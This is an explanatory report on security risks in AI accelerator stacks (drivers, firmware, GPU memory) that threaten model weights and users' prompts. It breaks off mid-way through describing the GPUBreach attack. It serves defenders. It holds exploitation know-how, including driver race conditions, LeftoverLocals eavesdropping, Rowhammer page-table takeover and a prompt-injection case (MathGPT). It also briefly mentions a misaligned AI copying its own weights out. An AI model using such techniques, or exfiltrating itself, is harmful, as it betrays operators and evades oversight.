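# Drivers, firmware, runtimes and device plugins as security risks on self-hosted AI accelerators

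## What runs with high privilege on an accelerator server

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), but some, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), are other kinds of chip. Instead of renting accelerators from a cloud provider, an organisation can buy servers that contain them and run its models there. These servers use firmware on the chip and on the server board, a driver inside the operating system, libraries that programs call, and services that monitor and allocate the hardware. The accelerator stack is all of this software, from the code on the chip to the program that runs the model. Much of it has more authority over the server than any ordinary application, and the same server holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

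Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model and pays only to run it, not to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), gives a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimated cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) for running a model of that kind. The report leaves out weights that anyone can download, but an organisation that runs a public model still has to protect its users' prompts, any weights it has trained further on its own data, and the server itself.

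### The path of one request

A company might serve a language model to its staff from a Linux server with four AMD chips, using the open-source model server vLLM. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, a typical deployment on four chips has six processes. An API server receives requests over HTTP and turns their text into tokens. An engine core decides which requests run at each step. Four workers, one per chip, load the model's weights and do the computing.

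All six normally run under one ordinary account, often inside one container. The API server does not need the weights, but it shares an account with processes that do, so it can usually open the same model files. That account can read the weights unencrypted, both in the files and in host memory while a worker loads them. Large models are split across workers. In vLLM's example, a model with 405 billion parameters (roughly 810 GB) runs on 16 chips, and each worker should need to load only about 50 GB. An attacker who can read one worker's memory gets a sixteenth of the model, or all of it if they can also read the model files.

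Each worker contains a runtime, the set of libraries that turns a model program into commands for the chip (CUDA for NVIDIA, ROCm for AMD). The runtime runs in the worker's memory with the worker's privileges, so a flaw in it usually gives an attacker no more access than the worker already had.

The runtime reaches the chip through an ioctl, a system call that carries a command to a driver. The Linux kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues* page describes this process for AMD chips that support user mode queues. The program sets aside memory for a queue of commands, with one pointer marking how far it has written and another marking how far the chip has read. It describes this queue to the driver in an ioctl. The driver checks the memory addresses, translates the description into the chip's own format and adds the queue to the list that the chip's scheduling firmware works through. The program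 can then submit work without the driver by writing commands into the queue, moving the write pointer and writing to a "doorbell", a small range of addresses mapped to the chip, which wakes the firmware.

The driver does most of its checking once, when a program creates a queue, and a mistake in those checks can weaken the boundary between an ordinary account and the operating system. The firmware then reads commands directly from the unprivileged program. A security monitor that records system calls will log the creation of the queue but none of the work that later passes through it.

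The kernel driver runs on the main processor as part of the operating system's core. It can read and change anything in host memory, including the memory of every worker. It also maintains the page tables that control which program can access which part of the chip's memory. The driver can therefore read the model weights unencrypted in both host memory and the chip's memory.

Below the driver, the chip has its own processors. For AMD GPUs, the Linux kernel documentation's *Core Driver Infrastructure* page lists several components, including a security processor that validates and loads the firmware of the other blocks, a microcontroller that manages power for the whole chip, and a copying engine that the driver uses to update page tables. None of them runs under a Linux account, and security software on the host can see little of what they do. What each one can read depends on the chip's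 design, so it makes sense to judge a component by its powers. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for NVIDIA chips, defining a party as privileged if it can do what the kernel driver can, such as read arbitrary GPU memory.

The Linux kernel documentation also describes files through which an administrator can write new firmware to an AMD GPU from the host. An attacker with root on the host can try the same, and if their firmware gets past the chip's own checks, it could survive a reinstallation of the operating system.

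At the bottom of the stack, the compute cores multiply the numbers of the request by the weights, which must both be unencrypted for this step. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires tamper protection around the compute cores and the accelerator's memory, as well as around the part of the chip that stores its keys. The worker then collects the result, the engine core passes it up to the API server, and the API server streams the text to the user.

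Several other privileged components run alongside this path. A management agent monitors the chip's health and may change its settings. A container toolkit, often running as root, makes the chip visible inside a container. On sites that use Kubernetes, which places containers on servers, a device plugin reports each server's accelerators and allocates them to containers. The server board also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that can power, reflash and control the server remotely. None of these components needs to read the model weights to do its job, but a flaw in any of them can give an attacker a way to reach the weights.

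### Direct memory access, containers and virtual machines

An accelerator uses direct memory access (DMA) to read and write host memory without the main processor copying each byte. Moving 50 GB of weights onto a chip would be very slow without it. However, if nothing restricts the chip's access, an attacker who controls the chip can read or overwrite any page of host memory, including the kernel's.

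The IOMMU, a piece of hardware between the devices and memory, restricts which memory each device can access. The kernel gives it a table of the pages that each device may use, and it blocks access to all others. However, that table has to include the memory through which the driver and the chip exchange messages. If the driver acts on what it finds there without checking it, a compromised chip can attack the driver through pages it is allowed to use. Lin and colleagues obtained root on the host in this way with the IOMMU switched on. Linux also has a pass-through setting, which some administrators choose for speed, in which a device can access host memory much as if there were no IOMMU. An inventory that records only that an IOMMU is present is therefore weak evidence that the host is protected.

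Containers and virtual machines restrict what a program can reach, whereas the IOMMU restricts what a chip can reach. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, but a container shares the host's. AMD's *Running ROCm Docker containers* (2026) therefore places the driver on the host. Every container that receives an accelerator calls that same driver, so a flaw in it weakens the isolation between containers. One of AMD's sample commands, for a development image, starts the container in privileged mode with access to the host's network and the user's home directory. Privileged mode removes most of the isolation a container provides, so an attacker inside hardly needs a driver flaw to escape.

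A virtual machine has its own kernel and, if the host assigns it a whole chip, its own copy of the driver. The IOMMU then restricts the chip to that virtual machine's memory. An attacker who compromises the driver gains control of that virtual machine and any model weights in it, but needs a second flaw, in the chip's firmware or the hypervisor that runs the virtual machines, to reach another.

### Stacks that the usual tools do not cover

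The details of the route above are specific to AMD. Other vendors divide the work between driver and firmware differently, but each has some version of the same layers, with its own code in each layer. An administrator who establishes that NVIDIA's driver doesn't have a particular flaw therefore still doesn't know whether Huawei's does.

A non-standard stack, as the term applies here, is an accelerator stack that an organisation's usual scanners, system images, staff and suppliers do not already cover. The definition is relative. A laboratory that has run nothing but AMD chips for five years would find NVIDIA's stack non-standard. For most organisations in 2026, though, it means any stack but NVIDIA's. The main candidates are:

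- AMD's Instinct series, such as the MI300X and MI350X, with the ROCm runtime;
- Intel's Gaudi, with Intel's Gaudi software;
- Huawei's Ascend, with a runtime called CANN;
- the cards of Tenstorrent, a North American chip company, with largely open-source software;
- Qualcomm's Cloud AI cards;
- Google's TPUs, which customers have mostly rented in Google's cloud and which matter here only where they stand in a customer's own data centre.

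Even the most closely studied stack has security problems. RAND noted in 2024 that researchers kept reporting high-severity flaws in GPU drivers, and that no public programmes paid them for doing so. A less common stack may have fewer known flaws either because its code is better or because hardly anyone has looked for them.

### How to read a CVE entry

When someone does find a flaw and makes it public, it usually receives a CVE identifier, such as CVE-2026 followed by a number. The year is that in which someone reserved or published the identifier, which can be long after the faulty code shipped. The entry names the product and the affected versions, describes the flaw briefly and links to the vendor's advisory. Often it also carries a CVSS score from 0 to 10 and, more usefully, the vector from which the score comes. In version 3.1 of CVSS, the vector of a typical driver flaw begins with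 `AV:L/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U` and ends with `C:H/I:H/A:H`.

AV is the attack vector. L (local) means the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine or log in to it, while N would mean the attack works over a network. AC:L means the attack needs no unusual conditions. PR is the level of privileges the attacker needs beforehand. Here it is low, meaning an ordinary account; N would mean none and H an administrator's account. UI:N means no user has to click on anything. S (scope) is U (unchanged) when the damage stays within the authority of the faulty component, and C (changed) when it crosses into another, as in an escape from a virtual machine. The last three letters are ratings for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, all high here.

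A flaw that requires local access and low privileges (AV:L, PR:L) can score 7.8 under CVSS, while the same flaw would score 9.8 if it were exploitable over the network without privileges (AV:N, PR:N). A team that patches in order of score will fix the 9.8 flaw first. That is sensible on an office laptop but can be a mistake on a shared accelerator server, where every customer, job and container that can call the driver has local access and low privileges. The base score does not account for who else can run code on the machine or what the model weights are worth.

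A severity score also does not measure whether anyone uses the flaw. RAND counted almost 30,000 flaws with scores of 9 or more over a decade, while a crowdsourced database listed at least 186 flaws from 2022 that attackers had exploited. Attackers also exploit old flaws. By RAND's account, the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, for which a patch had been available for more than two years. The important measure is exposure time, the number of days between attackers learning of a flaw and its fix running on the last affected server.

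### Who might attack

RAND sorts attacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop it. OC1 covers amateurs. OC2 covers professionals who make a moderate effort or pick no particular target. OC3 covers crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state agencies, which can run more than a hundred of them a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority.

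The levels are informed judgement, based on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. That judgement is less certain at the higher levels. RAND reports broad agreement on SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, some experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The experts largely agreed that insiders are a significant danger, and SL2 does not cover them.

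RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scheme to research ideas, which a thief can carry off in a brief conversation, and counts 44 ways to steal them. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay from the American think tank IFP, proposes a national programme to reach the top level. The March 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most concrete about hardware. It describes an OC5 operation as involving about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion, and it calls for accelerators that keep the weights from the host even when an attacker controls the host. On such a chip, a kernel driver flaw alone would not expose the weights. Commercial chips do not meet this requirement. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on a protected area of the main processor. They also count a misaligned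 AI model, which might try to copy itself out, as an insider, but their draft does not yet include measures specific to that case.

RAND's levels measure an attacker's means. For the accelerator stack it matters at least as much where the attacker starts.

Some attackers start with no code on the server. A stranger on the network can reach the API server and perhaps a BMC left exposed, but cannot call the driver. Other attackers, such as another tenant of the same machine, are allowed to run code there. Still others get code onto the server by deception. In one case that RAND cites, attackers replaced a component of PyTorch's prerelease packages with a malicious one that extracted sensitive data from the systems that installed it. A container image or model file can carry hostile code in the same way. An attacker who controls the text that an AI agent reads may also control the code it writes.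 RAND gives the early example of MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python and then ran the result. A crafted question gave an attacker access to the application's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords.

### What a flaw adds

Any flaw in the stack should be judged by how much more an attacker can read after using it than before. An attacker who already controls the process that holds the weights gains little from a driver flaw, but one in a neighbouring container gains access to the weights. The table applies this comparison to a flaw that lets any program with access to the accelerator take over the host's kernel.

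| Attacker | Starting point | What the driver flaw adds |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger on the network | No code on the server | Nothing, until another flaw lets the attacker run code there |
| Another tenant | A container with its own accelerator | The neighbours' weights and the whole host |
| Malicious image or model file | The container that loaded it | Little if that container holds the weights in question, everything if another one does |
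| Code written by an AI agent | A sandbox on the same host | Everything if the sandbox can reach the accelerator; otherwise the code cannot call the driver |
| Insider | An ordinary account, or root | As much as a tenant gains, or almost nothing |
| State | Any of the above | A quiet second step after a first foothold |

An attacker who moves from the worker's account to the kernel still gains some abilities. They can switch off monitoring that would have detected a large transfer of data out of the facility, read any other models on the same host, and try to plant firmware. If a model is split across several servers and each keeps only its own piece, control of one kernel still exposes only that server's piece.

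## Kernel drivers: the dispute over accelerator code in Linux and the flaws found since

A flaw in the kernel driver can expose the whole host to a neighbouring container, so it matters whether anyone outside the vendor can test that driver. Many kernel developers used to give this little thought because they believed a driver just passed data along. Corbet (2021), in *Not-a-GPU accelerator drivers cross the line*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, describes the kernel side of most GPU drivers as a simple channel between programs and the chip, similar to a network connection. The complexity lies in the vendor's user-space library, which builds the commands that the driver passes to the chip.

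Although the more sophisticated code is elsewhere, the kernel driver is still a security risk because it decides which memory each program may use. It is also large. In *Moneta*, Jung, Jang and colleagues (2025) counted about 925,000 lines of code in NVIDIA's open Linux driver and 225,000 in AMD's.

### The 2021 dispute over Gaudi

Linux maintainers normally accept a working driver regardless of what software will use it, but graphics drivers are the exception. In 2010 Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics subsystem (DRM), ruled that he would accept a GPU driver only if a working, freely licensed user-space program existed for it. Without such a program, he and his colleagues could not judge, test or maintain the kernel driver.

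Habana Labs, an Intel subsidiary, got its Gaudi driver into Linux through a collection of miscellaneous drivers, where Airlie's rule did not apply. In the summer of 2021, the company tried to add support for two kernel facilities that let devices share memory buffers and send data directly to each other. Graphics developers had built their own drivers around these facilities, and Airlie objected. He argued that a driver that needed them was effectively a GPU driver and should meet the same conditions.

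By then Habana had published free user-space code, but not the compiler that produces programs for the chip. Daniel Vetter, another graphics maintainer, said this meant outsiders could use the command queue but could not submit anything interesting through it. Oded Gabbay of Habana called the graphics rule "very extreme". He said it drove away AI companies that wanted to contribute to Linux but could not give away the software that contained their real intellectual property. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who had already accepted the new code, dropped it while the argument continued.

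Corbet presents the dispute mainly as one about maintenance and fairness between vendors. The security argument came from readers' comments on the article. An accelerator runs programs that read and write memory, and a reviewer who cannot interpret their instructions cannot tell which memory accesses the designers intended and which let a program escape the sandbox. Older drivers revealed something about the hardware because they operated its registers one by one. A modern driver often just maps a command queue into the program's memory, so a reviewer can read every line of the driver and still not know what the chip will do.

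The kernel developers eventually settled the dispute with a new subsystem, "accel", which entered Linux with version 6.2 in early 2023. The Gaudi driver moved there, though it later lost its maintainers. Accel reuses the graphics subsystem's code and follows its merging rules, so a new accelerator driver needs open user-space software that can exercise it. This rule makes outside testing possible but doesn't require it, and it doesn't apply to out-of-tree drivers, which vendors ship themselves.

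NVIDIA's driver is one of these. In May 2022 the company published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, but it kept CUDA closed and continued to ship the driver itself. The release would not have satisfied Airlie's rule, but it let security researchers build the driver with their own instrumentation inside it. Jung and colleagues chose the open modules for this reason, although the version they used lacked some of the closed version's functions, such as power management.

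### Whether a closed driver is harder to attack

Gabbay's case for closed software was commercial, but there is also a security case. An attacker without source code has to work out the driver's interface from machine code, which is slow. If the chip is also rare, the attacker must first obtain one. Open development can also help attackers, because a patch in a public repository reveals where the flaw was, perhaps weeks before the vendor's packaged driver contains the fix.

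All of this makes attacks harder, but it may not reduce the number of flaws. Most of the evidence on flaws comes from fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing can be done without a driver's source code. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that *GraphicsFuzz*, a tool that tested graphics drivers with small GPU programs called shaders, found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver its developers tried, across all the major GPU designers. One bug let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs. Another froze machines running NVIDIA's Linux driver, five years before NVIDIA opened its modules. *Keep Me Updated* (2024), a study of closed vendor files in Android phones, reports that preliminary experiments found 19 vulnerabilities in the files for Arm's Mali GPUs.

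These results come from phones and graphics cards, and the Mali files run in user space, not in the kernel. Still, the results show that closed GPU code has plenty of flaws and that outsiders can find some of them. Closed source also hinders defenders. Jung and colleagues needed source code to insert the checks that catch a faulty memory access when it happens. An academic group or a customer usually can't pay for months of reverse engineering, but a state agency can, and it can keep what it finds to itself. Closed source therefore gives some protection against casual attackers, but little against those most likely to want a frontier model's weights.

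Rarity protects accelerators less than it seems to, because it tends not to last. In the 2021 discussion, one reader predicted that AI chips would never attract hobbyists because hobbyists could not get hold of them. Another replied that Tenstorrent was promising a card for $750, and that data centres would eventually sell their old accelerators second-hand.

### How an ioctl goes wrong

An ioctl usually carries a small block of data in a layout the vendor has defined. The block may contain sizes, pointers to memory, and handles, which are numbers that identify objects inside the driver. The driver must treat every field as untrusted. It must also handle simultaneous calls from many threads of the same program.

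A program can trigger some errors with a single bad value. If the driver follows a pointer supplied by the program without checking it, the program can direct the driver to kernel memory. If the driver looks up an object that does not exist and uses the empty result, the kernel crashes from a null-pointer dereference, which seldom leads to anything worse on a modern Linux system.

Arithmetic can also fail, as when an integer overflow leads to an out-of-bounds write. Suppose a program asks for 65,537 items of 65,536 bytes each and the driver multiplies the two in a 32-bit number. The true product, 4,295,032,832, is too large for 32 bits, so the result wraps around to 65,536. The driver then reserves space for one item but writes 65,537.

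Other errors depend on timing. A use-after-free might happen like this, with an invented buffer whose handle is 7:

1. A program asks for a buffer. The driver creates a record in kernel memory with the buffer's address and size, and returns the handle 7.
2. Thread A asks the driver to fill buffer 7 with data. The driver looks up the handle and finds the record.
3. Before the driver goes any further, thread B asks it to free buffer 7. The driver deletes the record, and the kernel reuses that memory for something else, possibly for bytes that the program has chosen.
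4. The driver returns to thread A's request. It reads an "address" and a "size" from the place where the record used to be, and writes the data there.

The program has now written to kernel memory. Drivers usually prevent this with a reference count. When the driver looks up handle 7 for thread A, it adds one to a counter in the record, and it deletes the record only when the counter returns to zero. A driver may look up objects in hundreds of places, and omitting the count in one of them is enough to create this flaw.

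The second timing error is a check-then-use race. Here buffer 7 holds 4,096 bytes, and the request itself sits in memory that the program can still change:

1. The program asks the driver to copy 4,096 bytes into buffer 7.
2. The driver reads the length, compares it with the size of the buffer and accepts the request.
3. Another thread changes the length to 1,000,000.
4. The driver reads the length a second time in order to do the copying, and writes 995,904 bytes past the end of the buffer.

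A program may have less than a microsecond to change a request after the driver checks it and before the driver uses it, but the program can try again millions of times. To prevent this, the driver copies the whole request into kernel memory once, then checks and uses only that copy.

Real cases are more complicated and often need no race. *StepStone* (Zou, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a use-after-free in NVIDIA's driver that involves mmap, the system call a program uses to request that device memory be mapped into its own address space. The driver had freed the record of an allocation but kept a pointer to it elsewhere, and it followed that pointer when the program called mmap.

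### What AMD and NVIDIA have disclosed

The table shows three recent AMD flaws and the two flaws in NVIDIA's bulletin of January 2026 that matter most to a Linux server.

| Flaw | Component | Error | CVSS score | Fix available | Vendor's bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-36324 | AMD graphics driver | Unchecked pointer | 8.8 (version 3.1) | June 2025 for most cards | 10 February 2026 |
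| CVE-2025-21940 | AMD compute driver for Linux | Null pointer | 5.5 (version 3.1) | 21 July 2025 for Instinct | 10 February 2026 |
| CVE-2026-43603 | AMD GPU driver for Linux | Null pointer | 6.9 (version 4.0) | 15 July 2026 for Instinct | 8 September 2026 |
| CVE-2025-33219 | NVIDIA kernel module for Linux | Integer overflow | 7.8 (version 3.1) | By 28 January 2026 | 28 January 2026 |
| CVE-2025-33220 | NVIDIA virtual GPU manager | Use-after-free | 7.8 (version 3.1) | By 28 January 2026 | 28 January 2026 |

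The flaw with the highest score, CVE-2024-36324, matters least to most AI servers because AMD (2026) lists it for Radeon and Radeon PRO cards but not for any Instinct accelerator. AMD says the flaw could let an attacker supply a crafted pointer and possibly run code of their choice. The fixes for desktop cards are in AMD's Windows packages but not its Linux package, which suggests that the faulty code is in the Windows driver. For three data-centre cards, the PRO V520, V620 and V710, AMD gives no version number for a fix and advises owners to contact their AMD representative.

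CVE-2025-21940 has a much lower severity score but does affect Instinct chips, including the MI300X. Someone fuzzing the ioctls of AMD's compute driver found that the driver could crash while acquiring the buffers for a command queue, the step in which it does most of its checking.

The 2026 flaw also causes a crash. AMD's *Linux GPU Driver NULL Pointer Dereference* says the driver may fail to check an internal reference during a "clear" operation on graphics memory. The flaw affects every Instinct model from the MI210 to the MI355X, and two researchers at the security company SecMate reported it. Neither crash would give an attacker the model weights, but on a shared server one tenant could stop everyone's work, and do so again after each restart.

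AMD scored the 2026 flaw at 6.9 under a newer version of CVSS than it used for the 2025 flaw, so the higher score does not mean the flaw is worse. In the February bulletin, another denial-of-service flaw, CVE-2024-36316, scores 5.5 under the old version and 6.8 under the new one. Scores can also diverge within a version. Tenable's *CVE-2025-33219* (2026) gives NVIDIA's Linux flaw the same vector as AMD's crafted-pointer flaw except for scope, which is unchanged (S:U) for NVIDIA and changed (S:C) for AMD. That difference alone accounts for the gap between NVIDIA's 7.8 and AMD's 8.8. Either flaw may let a local user take over the kernel.

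NVIDIA's flaw is the more urgent one for a Linux server. It affects four branches of the driver, and Vulners' *CVE-2025-33219* (2026) lists versions 590.48.01, 580.126.09, 570.211.01 and 535.288.01 as the first safe releases. Two outside researchers, Sam Lovejoy and Valentina Palmiotti, reported it, according to Cyber Security News. CVE-2025-33220 affects sites that divide one GPU among several virtual machines. The software that divides the GPU runs on the host and handles requests from every guest, so a malicious guest could use it to attack the hypervisor. A guest with a whole chip to itself does not have this route. *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* (Underhill, 2026) reports that NVIDIA knew of no attacks using any of the January flaws. The company's next large bulletin, in May, covered 14 more flaws, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to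 update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*.

The dates in the table matter more for exposure time than the scores. AMD shipped the Instinct fix for CVE-2025-21940 on 21 July 2025 and published its bulletin 204 days later. For the 2026 flaw, the gap was 55 days. The delay helps customers who install each new driver as it appears, because they get the fix before most attackers hear of the flaw, but it doesn't help those who wait for a bulletin. An open driver leaves those who wait even worse off, because anyone can read the patch message in the kernel's public history. For CVE-2025-21940, that message is also the text of the CVE entry.

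None of this shows whose driver is safer, because the number of published flaws depends on how much code there is, how hard people look and what the vendor chooses to disclose. RAND complained in 2024 that nobody paid for flaws in GPU drivers. That has since improved, as AMD credits participants in its bug bounty programme with finding CVE-2024-36324.

### Why fuzzing reaches rare chips last

Most fuzzing of Linux uses syzkaller, a program that generates sequences of system calls. It needs a description of each call, including its fields, the values that make sense for them and the results that later calls use. Without this description, nearly every input fails the driver's first check. Syzkaller and syzbot, the automated service built on it, have found thousands of kernel bugs, but mostly in common parts such as networking and file systems.

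*A Survey of Fuzzing Open-Source Operating Systems* (2025) explains that a driver must also match and claim a device before a fuzzer can usefully test it. Drivers take input from the hardware too, through device registers and direct memory access, and a fuzzer that only makes system calls misses the bugs there. Fuzzing with a real chip installed is the obvious solution, but the number of parallel tests then depends on how many chips one can buy.

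Jung and colleagues found a way to fuzz GPU drivers on a server without a GPU. They first ran ordinary graphics and computing programs in a virtual machine with a real GPU and took snapshots of the whole machine while the driver was busy. They also recorded the system calls that followed each snapshot and the GPU's responses to the driver. Then they restored the snapshots on the server, where software used the recorded responses to imitate the GPU, and started fuzzing from those points. They ran 128 copies in parallel for 24 hours on each of three drivers, and afterwards confirmed every bug on a machine with a real GPU.

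This uncovered ten previously unknown bugs, five in NVIDIA's driver, three in AMD's and two in Arm's. With snapshots, the fuzzer reached about 17,100 basic blocks (stretches of code without a branch) in NVIDIA's driver, against 7,200 without snapshots or recordings. It found one out-of-bounds write only by starting from a snapshot taken 9,441 system calls into a program's run, because the faulty ioctl needed three valid handles that a fuzzer would almost never guess.

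AMD's three bugs, two of them use-after-frees, needed no such preparation. Two or three calls to a freshly started driver triggered each one. With the same computing power, testing also found more bugs per line in AMD's driver (three in 225,000 lines) than in NVIDIA's (five in 925,000). These numbers are too small to rank the drivers, but bugs this easy to trigger suggest that few people had looked for them before.

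Zou and colleagues had language models read the public documentation of libraries such as CUDA and write descriptions of the library functions, rather than of the driver's ioctls. The fuzzer then called those functions, and the closed libraries produced valid ioctls. The descriptions cost about $1,200 for four libraries, and the team estimates that newer models would reduce this to around $200. In 24 hours the method covered two to four times as much driver code as earlier tools. This somewhat overstates its advantage, because the team ran Moneta's call descriptions without its snapshots and recordings.

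A week of fuzzing on each of three drivers then found 11 new bugs, all in NVIDIA's. The NVIDIA tests used eight professional GPUs and four 32-core processors, while the AMD tests used one consumer card and one 8-core processor. NVIDIA's driver is also about five times as large, so the results don't show that AMD's driver is free of bugs. Zou and colleagues decline to rank the vendors.

The existing tools work less well even for AMD, the second most studied vendor. Zou and colleagues tried SyzDescribe on AMD's driver, and it could not identify any ioctl commands because the driver finds the right function through a lookup table and the tool was built for a different pattern. Both teams tested Radeon cards but not Instinct accelerators. The two product lines share much of their driver, but code that runs only on Instinct chips went untested. Neither team tested Gaudi, Ascend, Tenstorrent or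 Qualcomm hardware.

A fuzzer for one of those chips would need at least one working card, a driver that its developers can build with instrumentation, and either good documentation or weeks of manual work on the ioctl formats. The open user-space rule helps with the ioctl formats, but the kernel's maintainers are unlikely to do the rest of the work. Airlie said on the podcast SE Radio in 2026 that the graphics subsystem's developers do no fuzzing of their own. They respond to syzbot's reports, but give low priority to some that describe very unlikely crashes. More than 300 people now contribute to each release of the subsystem, and Airlie reviews little of what they send.

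That leaves the vendor and the customers who own the hardware. An organisation with a rack of uncommon accelerators has hardware that most researchers lack, and it could set aside one card and one server to fuzz each new driver for a week before installing it elsewhere. Even a simple fuzzer might find bugs as shallow as AMD's three. The test machine should hold no model weights and have no access to the production network, because fuzzing is meant to crash the kernel and may corrupt it.

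## Device memory: leftover data in 2024, induced bit errors in 2025 and 2026

Even a bug-free kernel driver would not fully separate the tenants of a shared accelerator, because the chip's own memory can leak or corrupt data. In 2024, researchers read data that other programs had left behind on chips from several vendors. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers flipped bits they had no permission to write in the memory of NVIDIA cards, and eventually used this to take over the host.

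Device memory is the gigabytes of DRAM that hold the model weights and the GPU's page tables. Local memory is a few megabytes inside the compute cores, where a GPU program keeps the piece of a matrix it is working on.

### LeftoverLocals

An operating system clears host memory before giving it to another process, but on some GPUs nothing cleared local memory between programs. Tyler Sorensen of the security company Trail of Bits discovered this flaw (CVE-2023-4969), and the company's *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes the test for it. One program repeatedly filled local memory with a known value. Another program, which could belong to a different user or run in a different container, repeatedly copied out the contents of local memory without writing to it first. If the known value appeared in the copy, the chip was vulnerable.

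The company tested 11 devices from seven vendors and also asked the vendors.

| Vendor | Status in January 2024 |
|---|---|
| AMD | Affected, with no fix yet |
| Apple | Affected, with fixes on some devices but not on the M2 MacBook Air |
| Qualcomm | Affected, with a firmware fix for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak in Trail of Bits' tests, but Google confirmed one on some chips; fix released in December 2023 |
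| NVIDIA and Arm | Not affected, according to the vendors |
| Intel | No leak on the hardware tested; Intel did not reply |

Trail of Bits suggests that NVIDIA's chips may have avoided the leak because academics had found similar ones on them years earlier. If so, the other vendors' chips were vulnerable partly because fewer people had examined them.

Trail of Bits showed what an attacker could gain from the leak by eavesdropping on a chat with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model ran in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. Each GPU call leaked about 5.5 MB, for a total of about 181 MB per query.

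These fragments included about 80 MB of weights, enough for the attacker to recognise a public model and download a full copy. The attacker then waited for the output layer, which multiplies a large matrix of weights *W* by a small vector *h* to produce a score for each possible next token. *W* was about 128 MB, too big to steal this way, but *h* was only about 4 KB and fitted entirely in local memory. The attacker could then compute *Wh* from the leaked *h* and the downloaded *W*, and read the model's answer. Some words were missing, repeated or wrong, but the text was easy to follow.

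Two features of the experiment made the attack easier. Trail of Bits replaced llama.cpp's routine for multiplying a matrix by a vector with a more typical one that keeps *h* in local memory, because the original would have required more complicated algebra. The model was also public, so *W* was available to download. An attacker facing a private model would have to assemble *W* from fragments. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that users' conversations were at risk, but weaker evidence that private weights were.

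The attacker's program for reading local memory can be under ten lines long and needs only ordinary permission to run code on the GPU. Drivers do not log such reads, so a victim is unlikely to notice them.

### AMD's optional fix

In its bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, AMD rates the flaw as medium severity and offers a new operating mode in which the GPU runs only one process at a time and clears its registers between processes. AMD expects the slowdown to depend mainly on how many processes would otherwise have run at the same time, with a smaller slowdown from clearing the registers, but gives no percentage.

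The mode is off unless an administrator switches it on. That was still the case when AMD revised the bulletin in July 2025, so owners should assume it is off until they have checked. On a server that gives each chip to a single vLLM worker, the mode should slow work only slightly. Sites that run several tenants on one chip would lose the most speed, but they also need the protection most.

AMD began releasing the necessary drivers in May 2024, with a host driver update that keeps virtual machines separate on the MI300X. It released the equivalent driver and firmware update for the MI210 on 9 June 2025, 510 days after the flaw became public. For programs that share an operating system, the bulletin lists ROCm 6.2.4 for the MI300X and MI300A and ROCm 6.3.1 for the MI210 and MI250. For some older cards, AMD lists no version and tells customers to contact its engineers.

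Installing these versions makes the mode available but does not turn it on, so a vulnerability scanner that only compares version numbers could mark a server as fixed while its chips still leak data. A check for this flaw has to cover the setting as well as the version.

Owners without a vendor fix can change their GPU programs so that each one overwrites local memory before it finishes. However, a compiler may remove these final writes as useless, and much of the code sits deep inside libraries. Trail of Bits expects many users to find this change difficult.

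### Rowhammer reaches GPUs

Rowhammer lets an attacker change data in memory, not just read it as LeftoverLocals did. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge that slowly leaks away, so it has to refresh every row of cells regularly, within 32 milliseconds for GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. Reading a row requires activating it, which slightly disturbs the rows next to it. A program needs only read access to its own rows to activate one many thousands of times before the next refresh, which can flip a bit in a neighbouring row.

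Memory manufacturers try to prevent this by tracking the most active rows and refreshing their neighbours early. But the tracker can follow only a limited number of rows, so attackers fill it by activating many decoy rows at the same time.

Researchers had been attacking the memory of ordinary processors in this way for more than a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that the attack also works on a separate graphics card. The card was an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation model with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same University of Toronto group, reports that the 2025 attack produced about two bit flips per bank (a block of roughly 128 MB on this card), or 16 per gigabyte.

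Even so few flips significantly reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models on the card. A single flip can do a lot of damage because, in a common 16-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. This attack is sabotage, though, and an operator can detect it by regularly comparing the weights in memory with a known good copy.

### From one flipped bit to the host

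*GPUBreach* turned the same kind of flip into a way to steal data. Lin and colleagues again used an RTX A6000, with error correction off and the IOMMU on. The attacker was an ordinary user allowed to run CUDA programs. In outline, the attack has four stages:

1. **Finding a weak bit.** The attacker hammers their own memory and notes which bits flip. The team found 34 such bits in six banks. Nine were in useful positions, which works out at about three hours of searching for each.
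2. **Taking over a page table.** The GPU's page tables are themselves in device memory. The attacker allocates memory in a pattern that leads the driver to put a page table on top of the weak bit, then flips the bit. One of the attacker's addresses now points to the wrong place, and the attacker gets the driver to put another page table there. The attacker can then edit their own page table.
3. **Reading other programs' memory.** By editing the table, the attacker can point their own addresses at any part of device memory. From the placing of the first page table to this point takes 17 seconds on average.
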